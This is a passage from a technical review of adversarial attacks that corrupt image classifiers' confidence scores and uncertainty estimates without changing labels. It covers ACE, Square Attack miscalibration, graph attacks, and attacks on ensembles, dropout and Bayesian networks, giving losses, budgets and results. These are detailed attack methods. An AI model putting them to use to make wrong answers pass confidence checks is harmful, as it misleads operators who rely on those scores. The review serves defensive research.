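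The steps of ACE suggest two ways this can happen. First, the gradient describes the network only close to the original image. Suppose a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.40, and moving a distance of 0.005 along the line raises it to 0.70. Further out, the network may respond differently, so that at 0.05 the confidence is back down to 0.45. The label is the same at both distances. An attacker with the larger budget tries 0.05 first, sees that the label hasn't changed and stops there, so the confidence rises by only 0.05 instead of 0.30.

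Halving causes a different problem for correct predictions, where a larger budget can lower confidence less than a smaller one. Suppose the label flips once an image has moved 0.006 along the line. With a budget of 0.005, ACE takes the whole step and leaves the image close to the decision boundary, with low confidence. With a budget of 0.05, it tries steps of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625, which all flip the label, and settles on 0.003125. The image ends up only about halfway to the boundary, so its confidence falls less.

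Galil and El-Yaniv chose the halving rule and the limit of 15 attempts arbitrarily and expected tuning them to strengthen the attack. They also suggested taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient each time, as projected gradient descent does. Checking the confidence score after each step and keeping only the changes that help would remove both problems.

### Many small changes

The calibration attacks by Obadinma and colleagues include that check. They define a loss for each direction and search for changes that reduce it. If $k$ is the predicted class, the losses for the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks are

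$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{under}} = p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j \qquad\qquad \mathcal{M}_{\text{over}} = 1 - p_k$$

The first is the top class's lead over the runner-up, and the second is 1 minus the confidence score.

The black-box version uses Square Attack. It picks a random square in the image, changes the pixels inside it, and runs the network again to get the new probabilities. It keeps the change only if the loss has fallen and the label is the same. It stops when the loss drops below 0.01 or after 1,000 attempts. Square Attack normally starts by altering the whole image, but Obadinma and colleagues left out that step because it often flipped the label.

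The other two attacks use the same two losses. The maximum miscalibration attack applies the underconfidence loss to images the classifier gets right and the overconfidence loss to those it gets wrong. The random confidence attack draws a target score between $1/K$ and 1 for each image and uses whichever loss moves the score towards it.

Obadinma and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset and averaged over three training runs. Their budget was 0.05 for each pixel, or about 13 brightness steps. That is ten times the largest white-box budget in the main ACE tests, and more than the 8 steps allowed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks that resist label-flipping attacks. These are the black-box results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100:

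| Attack | Average queries | ECE | KS error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | 74.3 | 0.540 | 0.479 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | 16.0 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 72.9 | 0.606 | 0.497 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | 68.9 | 0.558 | 0.461 | 0.514 |

About 73 queries per image were enough to raise expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.052 to 0.606. The maximum miscalibration attack raised ECE from 0.064 to 0.616 on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and from 0.019 to 0.419 on a ResNet-50 classifying German traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, it consistently produced more miscalibration than the ordinary Square Attack, which tries to flip labels.

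Under the overconfidence attack, the network's average confidence is 0.996, so the 12% of answers that are wrong also have scores close to 1. A system that accepts any answer scoring above 0.9 would accept nearly all of the wrong ones. The attack looks mild in the table because the network is usually right.

Lowering the budget did not reduce the harm much. Obadinma and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 0.25 and found that ECE rose steeply at first and soon levelled off. They also ran the attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 5, which did less harm. The maximum miscalibration attack produced a lower ECE with the $L_2$ budget in all six combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50, for example, ECE reached 0.496 instead of 0.606. The $L_2$ budget is smaller, since changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.05 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 19.

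### Did the random attack reach its targets?

If the attack had moved every confidence score to its random target, confidence would have been unrelated to correctness, and the ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100 would have been about 0.39. Obadinma and colleagues measured 0.558, slightly higher than when they lowered every score.

The stopping rule may explain this. In the published algorithm, the random attack stops early only when the score exactly equals the target, which almost never happens because a network's scores have many decimal places. The search would then continue until the ordinary loss fell below 0.01 or the attempts ran out, and the target would determine only whether the score went up or down.

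The published averages fit this explanation well. On traffic signs, the ResNet-50 starts with an average confidence of 0.980, so only about 2% of random targets lie above the original score. Mixing 98% of the underconfidence result (0.591) with 2% of the overconfidence result (0.998) predicts an average confidence of 0.599, which matches the published figure. The same calculation for the vision transformer on CIFAR-100 predicts 0.472, and the published figure is 0.471. If the explanation is right, these tests provide little evidence about whether the attack leaves ordinary-looking scores, which was its main attraction.

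### Why the attacks fall short of the bound

The measured ECE of 0.606 is well short of the bound of $1 - q/K$, which is 0.99 for this ResNet-50. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of attempts, but two classes tied near 0.5 would satisfy their underconfidence loss and give an ECE of about 0.56. Putting the top two classes at 0.012 and 0.011, with the other 98 close behind, would damage calibration far more but would not reduce the loss any further.

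The estimate of 0.56 is not in the paper, but the paper's own figures provide a way to check it. Let $r$ be the average confidence of right answers after the attack and $w$ that of wrong ones. If errors in opposite directions do not cancel within a bin, then

$$q\,r + (1-q)\,w = 0.502 \qquad\qquad q\,(1-r) + (1-q)\,w = 0.606$$

where the first equation is the average confidence and the second is ECE. With $q = 0.881$, the solution is $r \approx 0.44$ and $w \approx 0.95$. The KS error supports this. It should be about $q(1-r) = 0.49$, because the running total peaks after the low-scoring right answers, and the measured value is 0.497. So right answers stopped a little below one half, where a near-tie with some probability left over for other classes would put them, and wrong answers came close to 1. ECE exceeded 0.56 because the right answers ended up below 0.5.

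The explanation by Obadinma and colleagues is more plausible for the other two datasets. The same calculation gives an average confidence in correct answers of 0.61 on Caltech-101 and 0.59 on traffic signs. Many of these images had not reached a tie when the search ended, so more attempts or a larger budget might have helped.

Two later papers replace the loss. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang and colleagues also argue that shrinking the gap between the top two classes does not push the probabilities towards being equal. Their loss measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, so it keeps falling until all the classes are equally probable. They use it to attack graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network, such as accounts in a payment system, partly from information about their neighbours.

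Graphs also make it harder to keep the label. An attacker adds or removes links, and a link cannot be halved. A single link can flip the label, and many of their first attempts, especially on predictions with a confidence of about 0.55, ended without any usable change. They therefore estimate beforehand whether a link is safe. If $m$ is the predicted class, $n$ the runner-up, and $\Delta A_{ij}$ the change to the link between members $i$ and $j$, the label should survive if

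$$(p_m - p_n) + \frac{\partial (p_m - p_n)}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij} > 0$$

The attack ranks links by how much they lower confidence and by whether they pass this test. It keeps several partial solutions at once, so that one bad choice does not end the search. If a label flips, the attack switches to a loss meant to restore it.

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, work with images. Their loss adds two terms: one rewards the correct label, and the other, with weight $\lambda$, rewards equal probabilities. The loss is smallest when the correct class has probability

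$$p_k = \frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}$$

For ten classes and $\lambda = 5$, the correct class has a probability of 0.25 and every other class has about 0.08. Increasing $\lambda$ lowers the confidence further but narrows the correct class's lead, and in their tests on CIFAR-10 the predicted label changed for more images as $\lambda$ grew.

The preprint's main illustration is a photograph of a Samoyed dog, which a ResNet50 labels correctly with 40.1% confidence. After a change of at most 0.03 per pixel, the label is still correct but the confidence is 2.3%. Since the predicted class has the highest score, dozens of other classes must share the remaining probability. This one image shows that such changes exist, but the preprint does not establish how often the method lowers confidence this much, because the tables meant to compare it with an earlier underconfidence attack are empty.

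Lowering the confidence of a correct answer from 0.44 to 0.02 greatly increases ECE but does little additional harm to most users, because 0.44 is already below any threshold a cautious operator would set.

### Lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it

Obadinma and colleagues compared attacks that raise confidence with attacks that lower it. They chose test images whose confidence started within one point of 80% or 90%, and counted the queries needed to move each score by ten points. With the ResNet-50, the raised scores in the 90% group ended at about 99%.

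| Network and dataset | Start | Queries to lower | Queries to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 80% | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 90% | 11.7 | 98.5 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 80% | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 20.0 | 883.7 |

Part of the difference comes from the softmax function, which squeezes scores together near 1. Before softmax, confidence is naturally measured as the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$. Going from 90% down to 80% changes this by 0.8, while going from 90% up to 99% changes it by 2.4. Going from 80% down to 70% changes it by 0.5, and going from 80% up to 90% changes it by 0.8. The ratio of those two distances is 1.5, which matches the ratio of the query counts for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, so from 80% the network was about equally easy to push in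 either direction per unit of log-odds.

For the vision transformer, raising scores took six times as many queries as lowering them from a starting confidence of 80%, and 44 times as many from 90%. These gaps are far larger than the shape of softmax can account for. One plausible reason is that a random square is more likely to disturb the evidence for the predicted class than to add to it. A white-box attacker can follow the gradient instead of trying random squares, so the gap could be smaller in that setting.

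Cheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that overconfidence is easier to produce than underconfidence. But their overconfident examples come from an ordinary attack that flips the label and ends with high confidence in a wrong class, so they aren't comparing two label-preserving attacks.

The query counts may not reliably measure how much effort the attacks take. In the main results on Caltech-101, the random attack on the vision transformer averages 129 queries, with a median of 315. That is impossible if both numbers describe the same images, because when half the values are at least 315, the average must be at least 157. One of the figures probably leaves out attacks that never reached their stopping point, or counts them differently. The CIFAR-100 figures do not have this inconsistency.

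### Knowing the weights did not always help

In tests by Obadinma and colleagues, white-box attacks were often milder than black-box ones, even though an attacker who knows the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can. With the same budget of 0.05, the white-box version of the maximum miscalibration attack, built on projected gradient descent (PGD), raised the ECE of the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 to only 0.187, against 0.606 for the black-box version built on Square Attack. For the vision transformer, the figures were 0.260 and 0.616. The two versions did about equal harm only on Caltech-101, where the white-box attack on the vision transformer did slightly more (0.488 against 0.415).

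Obadinma and colleagues say the attack is difficult because it must keep the label unchanged. The gradient steps that would change the confidence most are also most likely to flip the label, so the attack rejects them. To make any progress, they applied each step to a random subset of the image's values, about 5% when lowering confidence and about 80% when raising it.

The size of the steps is probably as important. Each of their ten steps moved a pixel by 5/255, or about 0.02. That is nearly four times the entire budget that the white-box version of ACE used to bring ImageNet classifiers close to the worst possible order. The comparison is rough because the datasets and measures differ, but it suggests that shorter steps would have flipped fewer labels and done more harm. The low white-box figures come from a weak version of the attack, so they are not evidence that these networks resist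 an attacker who knows their weights.

### Do larger networks hold up better?

Larger networks took more queries to attack but ended up with similar damage. Obadinma and colleagues ran the black-box maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100 with networks of different sizes:

| Network | Accuracy | Average queries | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.4% | 52.9 | 0.037 | 0.531 |
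| ResNet-50 | 88.1% | 72.9 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| ResNet-152 | 88.3% | 80.5 | 0.051 | 0.539 |
| Vision transformer, base | 93.5% | 104.8 | 0.064 | 0.616 |
| Vision transformer, large | 93.6% | 122.1 | 0.037 | 0.531 |
| Swin, small | 89.9% | 120.3 | 0.036 | 0.511 |
| Swin, base | 93.9% | 153.4 | 0.034 | 0.464 |
| Swin, large | 94.3% | 137.5 | 0.026 | 0.461 |

Swin, a vision transformer variant that compares patches within small windows, was the hardest of the three families to miscalibrate. But even its largest version's ECE rose from 0.026 to 0.461. Needing 150 queries instead of 50 would not deter many attackers.

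Higher accuracy does not protect a classifier from underconfidence attacks, and may make them more harmful by widening the gap between its lowered confidence and its accuracy. Dang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for graphs in *The Confidence Trap*, arguing that models with higher accuracy or more classes are more vulnerable.

Obadinma and colleagues also trained networks on versions of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had up to 100 times as many images as others. The more unequal the class sizes, the worse the calibration after the attack, for both the ResNet and the vision transformer.

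They also looked for traces of the attack inside the ResNet-50. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the prediction barely changed, especially after overconfidence attacks, and they concluded that the attack acts mainly in the final classification layer. That explanation is incomplete, because the layer's weights stay fixed and its output can change only if its input from the earlier layers changes. Their plots of that input, for a network that separates bicycles from trains, show that overconfidence attacks moved the two classes further apart and underconfidence attacks crowded most images together near the decision boundary.

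### Attacking without the true labels

ACE and the maximum miscalibration attack both require knowing which predictions are right. The attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) instead treats answers with high confidence scores as right and those with low scores as wrong, then lowers the high scores and raises the low ones.

It targeted recent models that answer questions about images, including InternVL3.5-2B and Molmo2-4B. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the attack, AUROC was between 0.262 and 0.461 in every test, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. An attacker who knew the correct answers could reverse the order almost completely.

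This attack doesn't depend on language, so it should also work on ordinary classifiers. If an attacker exactly reverses the order of the confidence scores, an AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.4, so the classifiers with the most informative scores lose the most. The attack fails on answers whose scores were already misleading, because lowering the score of a high-confidence mistake or raising the score of a low-confidence correct answer improves the ranking.

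A model's owner can corrupt its confidence by changing the weights instead of the image. With the method in *Confidential Guardian* (2025), an owner could lower the model's confidence for certain people while keeping their labels correct, then turn them away and blame the model's uncertainty.

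## Do ensembles and Bayesian methods resist these attacks?

Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks make several predictions for each input. An attacker has to corrupt many of them with one change, which makes small attacks less effective. This protection nearly disappears when an attacker who knows the weights can change each pixel by slightly more than one brightness step. Most of the evidence comes from papers published between 2020 and 2024, on image networks that were often already several years old.

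### From several predictions to one uncertainty estimate

Ensembles get their predictions from separately trained networks, and dropout gets them from repeated runs of one network. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, that gives more probability to weights that fit the training data. It classifies an input by running the network with several sets of weights drawn from the posterior.

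Nobody can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples it most accurately but is too slow for large networks. Variational inference takes less computation because it fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

If $p^{(s)}$ is the list of class probabilities in prediction $s$, all three methods average over the $S$ predictions:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p^{(s)}$$

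The largest value in $\bar{p}$ can serve as the confidence score, and the entropy of $\bar{p}$ as a measure of uncertainty. As Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attacking Bayes*, that entropy has two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\left(p^{(s)}\right) + I$$

The first part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. The second part, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model, and it is zero when all the predictions are the same. A simpler measure of disagreement is the variance:

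$$V = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left\|p^{(s)}\right\|^2 - \left\|\bar{p}\right\|^2$$

Suppose five networks classify an input into one of two classes. The table shows two ways in which their average can come to 0.6.

| Probability of class one | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
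| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

In the first row, all the networks rate the input as ambiguous. In the second, each network is certain of its prediction, but the predictions conflict. The average prediction and its entropy are the same in both rows, so only the variance and the mutual information reveal the disagreement.

### Why averaging should weaken an attack

If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is small, the confidence score can change by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in its gradient. Write $g_s$ for the gradient of network $s$. The gradient of the averaged score is the average of the $g_s$, and

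$$\left\|\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} g_s\right\|_1 \le \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\left\|g_s\right\|_1$$

An ensemble's sensitivity equals the average sensitivity of its networks only if brightening a pixel never raises one network's score while lowering another's. If two networks have gradients of +3 and −1 at a pixel, the average gradient is +1, although the networks' average sensitivity is 2. A small change to the input therefore moves the ensemble's score less than it moves a typical member's.

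This only covers small changes to the input. If larger changes are allowed, the attacker can look for a direction that affects all the networks. Such directions often exist, because attacks made for one network tend to work on others.

### Three ways to attack the uncertainty estimate

Ledda and colleagues tested three attacks on the CIFAR-10 photographs in their 2023 paper. The attacks differ in what they minimise.

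- **The minimum variance attack** minimises $V$ directly, or in practice its logarithm.
- **The auto-target attack** minimises $-\ln \bar{p}_c$, where $c$ is the most likely wrong class. It comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout and tries to change the label.
- **The stabilizing attack** minimises the same quantity, but $c$ is the class that the model already considers most likely.

The minimum variance attack makes the predictions agree, but the answer they agree on can still be uncertain. For example, the attack could turn the second row of the table above into the first, which would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0 but leave the entropy at 0.67. A system that measures uncertainty by entropy would not detect this change.

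The stabilizing attack lowers both measures. Suppose it raises the average probability of the leading class to $1-\eta$. Since no list of probabilities has a squared length above 1, the variance is at most

$$1 - (1-\eta)^2 \le 2\eta$$

The individual predictions cannot differ much, because a few low values would pull the average down. The entropy of the average also approaches zero as $\eta$ shrinks. With ten classes and an average probability of 0.99, the variance is at most 0.02 and the entropy at most 0.08. The predicted label stays the same, as in other overconfidence attacks.

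Ledda and colleagues ran each attack for 150 steps with budgets of up to 8/255, averaging over 30 random dropout passes at each step. On their dropout networks, the stabilizing attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the other two attacks did. Neither it nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy. The auto-target attack was slower at first because it had to change the label, and on some networks it never matched the other two.

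An ordinary attack program also saves the wrong image for lowering uncertainty, because it keeps the first one that changes the label. That image lies just past the decision boundary, so its uncertainty is high. When Ledda and colleagues instead kept the image with the lowest uncertainty, uncertainty fell steadily as the budget grew.

They also attacked Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which makes only one prediction per input. DUQ stores a reference point for each class and measures uncertainty by the distance from the input's features to the nearest one. The attack moves the features towards a reference point, so the same change to the image that flips the label also lowers the uncertainty.

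Their last test was on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. Uncertainty is usually highest at the edges of objects, and the minimum variance attack had trouble reducing it there. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, lowered the uncertainty everywhere. But this attack erases the object from the output, so it changes the predicted labels.

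### Attacking the plain softmax score

Galil and El-Yaniv found that attackers can usually corrupt dropout's uncertainty estimate more by switching dropout off and attacking the ordinary softmax score than by targeting the estimate directly. The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000 after white-box attacks with a budget of 0.005 on two networks trained on ImageNet. Higher values mean more damage.

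| Network | Uncertainty measure | Attack on the measure itself | Attack on softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Entropy, 30 passes | 587.6 | 622.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | Variance, 10 passes | 453.2 | 624.3 |
| VGG16 | Entropy, 30 passes | 433.9 | 502.9 |
| VGG16 | Entropy, 10 passes | 521.2 | 408.0 |
| VGG16 | Variance, 10 passes | 414.5 | 565.9 |

The softmax attack did more damage than attacking the entropy directly in four of the five tests. The exception, VGG16 with ten passes, may be unreliable, because going from 30 passes to ten lowered the AURC after the softmax attack by 95 points but hardly changed the negative log-likelihood or Brier score. By negative log-likelihood, the softmax attack did more damage in this test too (3.78 against 3.27). With a tiny budget of 0.00005, attacking the entropy directly did slightly more damage.

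Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that softmax lets the attacker directly target the distance to the decision boundary. This matters because when the passes nearly agree, the variance is close to zero and its gradient depends on the small differences between them. Those differences come from which units happened to be off, and that changes each time the model runs. Moving a correct prediction towards the boundary is more reliable than following this gradient, because the passes are then more likely to disagree whichever units are off.

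Feng and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to flip labels on a dropout network that tells cats from dogs. The gradients became too small during the attack. They first attacked the network with dropout off, then switched dropout on and continued the attack to reduce the uncertainty. This cut accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector that relied on uncertainty.

SelectiveNet has a separate output, the selector head, that learns which inputs to answer at a chosen coverage. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked two SelectiveNets trained on CIFAR-10, with a white-box budget of 0.005. The version built on VGG16 answered 77.8% of the inputs and got 0.67% of those wrong. This error rate, the selective risk, rose to 7.72% when they attacked the selector head and to 8.29% when they attacked the softmax score. For the ResNet18 version, which answered 64.8% of the inputs, the risk rose from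 0.12% to 7.47% with the selector-head attack and to 7.96% with the softmax attack.

The softmax attack raised selective risk almost to its maximum, which left little room for a larger difference between the two attacks. The VGG16 version gets 6.46% of all inputs wrong. If all of those mistakes are among the 77.8% of inputs it answers, the selective risk is 6.46/0.778, or 8.30%. The softmax attack reached 8.29%. For ResNet18, the same calculation gives a maximum of 7.98%, and the attack reached 7.96%. In both cases the selector let through virtually every mistake, so users would have had a lower error rate if they had accepted every answer.

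The selector head probably failed under an attack on a different output because the two outputs share the same underlying network. When an attack makes the features of a correctly classified image look like those of an image the classifier is unsure about, the selector receives the altered features too.

### Larger ensembles resist small changes

Galil and El-Yaniv also tested ensembles of three, five and ten ResNet50 networks with white-box attacks. Larger ensembles are more accurate, which changes the worst AURC they can have. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the published AURC and error rates, therefore show how far each attack moved the AURC from its original value towards the worst possible one.

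| Networks | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Share of worst damage, 0.0005 | Share of worst damage, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 39% | 95% |
| 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 22% | 94% |
| 5 | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 18% | 93% |
| 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 14% | 91% |

An ensemble of ten networks cut the damage by almost two thirds at the smaller attack budget but made little difference at the larger one. This fits the gradient argument, under which ensembles should help only against small changes. Saving an image in an ordinary file would erase changes as small as 0.0005, so ensembles help most against attackers who can feed numbers straight into the model.

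Black-box attacks did less harm, and the amount depended on the attacker's substitute networks. With a budget of 0.05, they raised the AURC of an ensemble of five ResNet50s from 63.8 to 381 when the substitutes were other ResNet50s, and to 290.8 when the substitutes were EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG16. Random ranking would give an AURC of about 224, so in both cases the ensemble's confidence scores ranked its answers worse than chance.

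Ensembling alone does not explain the 290.8. A single ResNet50 reached 456.6 when attacked through substitutes that matched it, so the fair comparison is with 381. Single networks of other designs, attacked through ResNet50 substitutes, ended between 298 and 360, only slightly worse than the ensemble did against mismatched substitutes. The mismatch therefore probably accounts for much of the apparent protection.

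### Why two studies rank the methods differently

Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the least robust method they tested and dropout the most robust. Before the attack, their ensembles of five networks had about the same uncertainty as networks trained with dropout. An attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the variance to around $10^{-6}$ for the ensembles and around $10^{-4}$ for dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv had earlier concluded that ensembles were more resilient than single networks.

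These conclusions are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, while Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested dropout, but on MobileNetV2 and VGG16, whereas their ensembles were ResNet50s.

The 2023 attack was also stronger. It took 150 steps with a budget of about 0.031, while Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box attack on ensembles took one step with a budget of at most 0.005. The ensemble's advantage had nearly disappeared at 0.005, so a much stronger attack would probably remove the rest.

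An attacker who knows the weights of an ensemble can compute the exact gradient of the networks' average, because the same five networks run every time. With dropout, each pass uses a random combination of units, so the attacker must find a change to the input that works for combinations the attack has never tried. This randomness also keeps the passes from agreeing completely, which may be why the variance leveled off at a higher value.

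Where dropout is placed also matters. Ledda and colleagues put it after every convolutional and linear layer, but the standard PyTorch versions of MobileNetV2 and VGG16, which Galil and El-Yaniv used, have it only in the last few layers. The earlier layers are therefore identical in every pass, and an attack that shifts their features shifts all the passes together. In Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box tests, MobileNetV2 ended at 622.9 with dropout and 624.8 without it, so dropout gave almost no protection. In black-box tests it helped a little (275 with dropout, 318 without), and running 30 passes instead of ten made no difference.

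The two papers also measured different kinds of damage. A lower variance is not necessarily more harmful. If an operator rejects inputs with a variance above 0.01, values of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ both pass. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Ledda and colleagues measured how far uncertainty fell, which does not show whether right answers still rank above wrong ones in confidence. Their judgement that dropout is the most robust rests mainly on tests with out-of-distribution images. They tested only attacks that lower uncertainty, whereas ACE also raises it on correct answers.

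Ensembles are a better choice than a single network against tiny input changes, and dropout throughout a network may preserve some variance under a strong overconfidence attack. Neither result shows that the uncertainty estimate is reliable after a determined white-box attack.

### An attack built on one member of an ensemble

An attacker may know one of the networks in an ensemble but not the others. Obadinma and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-100 with an ensemble that averages the predictions of a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. They made underconfidence attacks using only the transformer, then gave the altered images to the ResNet alone and to the ensemble.

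| Target | Attack | ECE | KS error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.051 | 0.035 | 0.916 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.780 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 0.196 | 0.194 | 0.729 |
| Ensemble | None | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.920 |
| Ensemble | Square Attack | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.708 |
| Ensemble | PGD | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.637 |

Obadinma and colleagues conclude that an ensemble does not fully protect against these attacks. Under the PGD version, the ensemble's average confidence fell by 28 points and its ECE was 0.048. ECE can stay that low only if accuracy fell too, so the low ECE is not good evidence that the ensemble protects well.

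The paper's table does not include accuracy, but the KS error puts bounds on it. The KS error is never smaller than the difference between accuracy and average confidence, because the running total used to compute it ends at that difference. The ensemble's accuracy was therefore between about 90% and 94% before the attacks, between 62% and 65% after the PGD attack, and at most 79% after Square Attack.

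The attack preserved the transformer's labels because it checked them at every step, but it never checked the ensemble's labels, and many of them flipped. The result shows that an attack on one member can badly damage an ensemble, but not that the damage would go unnoticed, since anyone measuring accuracy would see it. The black-box version of ACE avoids this problem by querying the target model for its label after each change.

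### When Bayesian averaging cancels the gradient

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that, under idealised conditions, the gradient of the loss averaged over a Bayesian posterior is exactly zero. An attack that relies on this gradient then has no direction to follow.

The proof starts from the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of all possible images. This part is called the data manifold. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training drives the loss to zero everywhere on the manifold. Moving along the manifold therefore cannot change the loss, so any gradient must point away from it.

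For each set of weights whose gradient points away from the manifold in one direction, the proof constructs another set that makes the same predictions on the manifold but has the opposite gradient. The two sets fit the training data equally well, so if the prior does not favour either, they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, the true posterior and an uninformative prior over the weights. Carbone and colleagues expected much of the protection to remain in practice, where these conditions hold only roughly. They also argued that averaging networks trained on different random samples of the data would not help, since those networks differ along the manifold instead of away from it.

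The result concerns the loss, and the argument behind it offers less comfort about uncertainty. Suppose the output of network $s$ changes at a rate $v_s$ as an input moves away from the manifold, and these rates cancel on average. After a distance $d$, the average output has not changed, but the variance of the outputs is about

$$d^2 \cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} v_s^2$$

The opposite slopes that protect the average therefore make the networks disagree more. An attacker could raise uncertainty by moving the input off the manifold, without using the gradient of the loss.

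### Bayesian networks under corrected attacks

Carbone and colleagues supported the theorem with experiments on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They extended the work in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022). Feng and colleagues report that correcting the attack code lowered accuracy on MNIST under a PGD attack from the originally reported 97.0% to 2.2% with HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.07% with variational inference. They dispute the experiments but not the theorem.

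One error was applying softmax twice. A Bayesian network already returns probabilities, but standard attack programs expect logits and apply softmax again. If a prediction gives one of ten classes a probability of 1, a second softmax reduces it to 0.23, and the loss then barely responds to changes in the image. The code also averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction. Very large logits also made many gradients exactly zero. These problems made the attack fail, so the networks looked robust.

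Feng and colleagues then tested whether Bayesian uncertainty could at least reveal an attack. They mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and rejected the most uncertain first. Their score is the accuracy on the images that remain, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%.

Their strongest attack flipped the label in 40 steps and spent another 40 reducing the uncertainty, without needing the true label. These are the scores after it, in per cent:

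| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2 | 41.3 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational inference over weights | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Variational inference over functions | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

Every method except HMC on MNIST did worse than random rejection, because it rejected clean images before adversarial ones. An attack that only flipped labels was often nearly as effective, since it moved images so far into the wrong class that their uncertainty fell anyway. HMC resisted the attacks best, and its score on MNIST suggests that good posterior samples are still somewhat useful for detecting them. But the HMC networks had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would do better.

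Separating epistemic from total uncertainty didn't help either. Smith and Gal had claimed in 2018 that epistemic uncertainty, estimated with dropout, could detect adversarial pictures of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found errors in that code too. One error reduced the noisy comparison images almost to black and white, which made them nearly identical and gave them very low uncertainty. After the errors were fixed, detection was no better than chance, whichever kind of uncertainty they used.

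The attacker changes the label in all of these detection tests, so they are indirect evidence about label-preserving attacks. However, the last 40 steps of the strongest attack amount to an overconfidence attack, and it usually succeeded.

There is less evidence about attackers who cannot see the posterior. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) reported that Bayesian networks were much more robust than an ordinary network to adversarial images generated using the ordinary network. Feng and colleagues could not check this because no code was available, and they leave such transfer attacks to future work.

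## Can an attack hide unfamiliar inputs or distort prediction sets?

An out-of-distribution input has no correct label among those the classifier can return. For example, a classifier trained only on the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 will mislabel any photograph of a house number. The only useful response is high uncertainty, so that the system declines the input. Accuracy tests leave such inputs out. An attack on them does harm only by lowering the uncertainty estimate enough that the system accepts an input it would have refused.

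### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

The attacker's task is also easier than in a label-preserving attack. The label is wrong anyway, so the attacker does not have to keep it and can push the input towards whichever class is easiest to reach:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \max_{k}\ p_k(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

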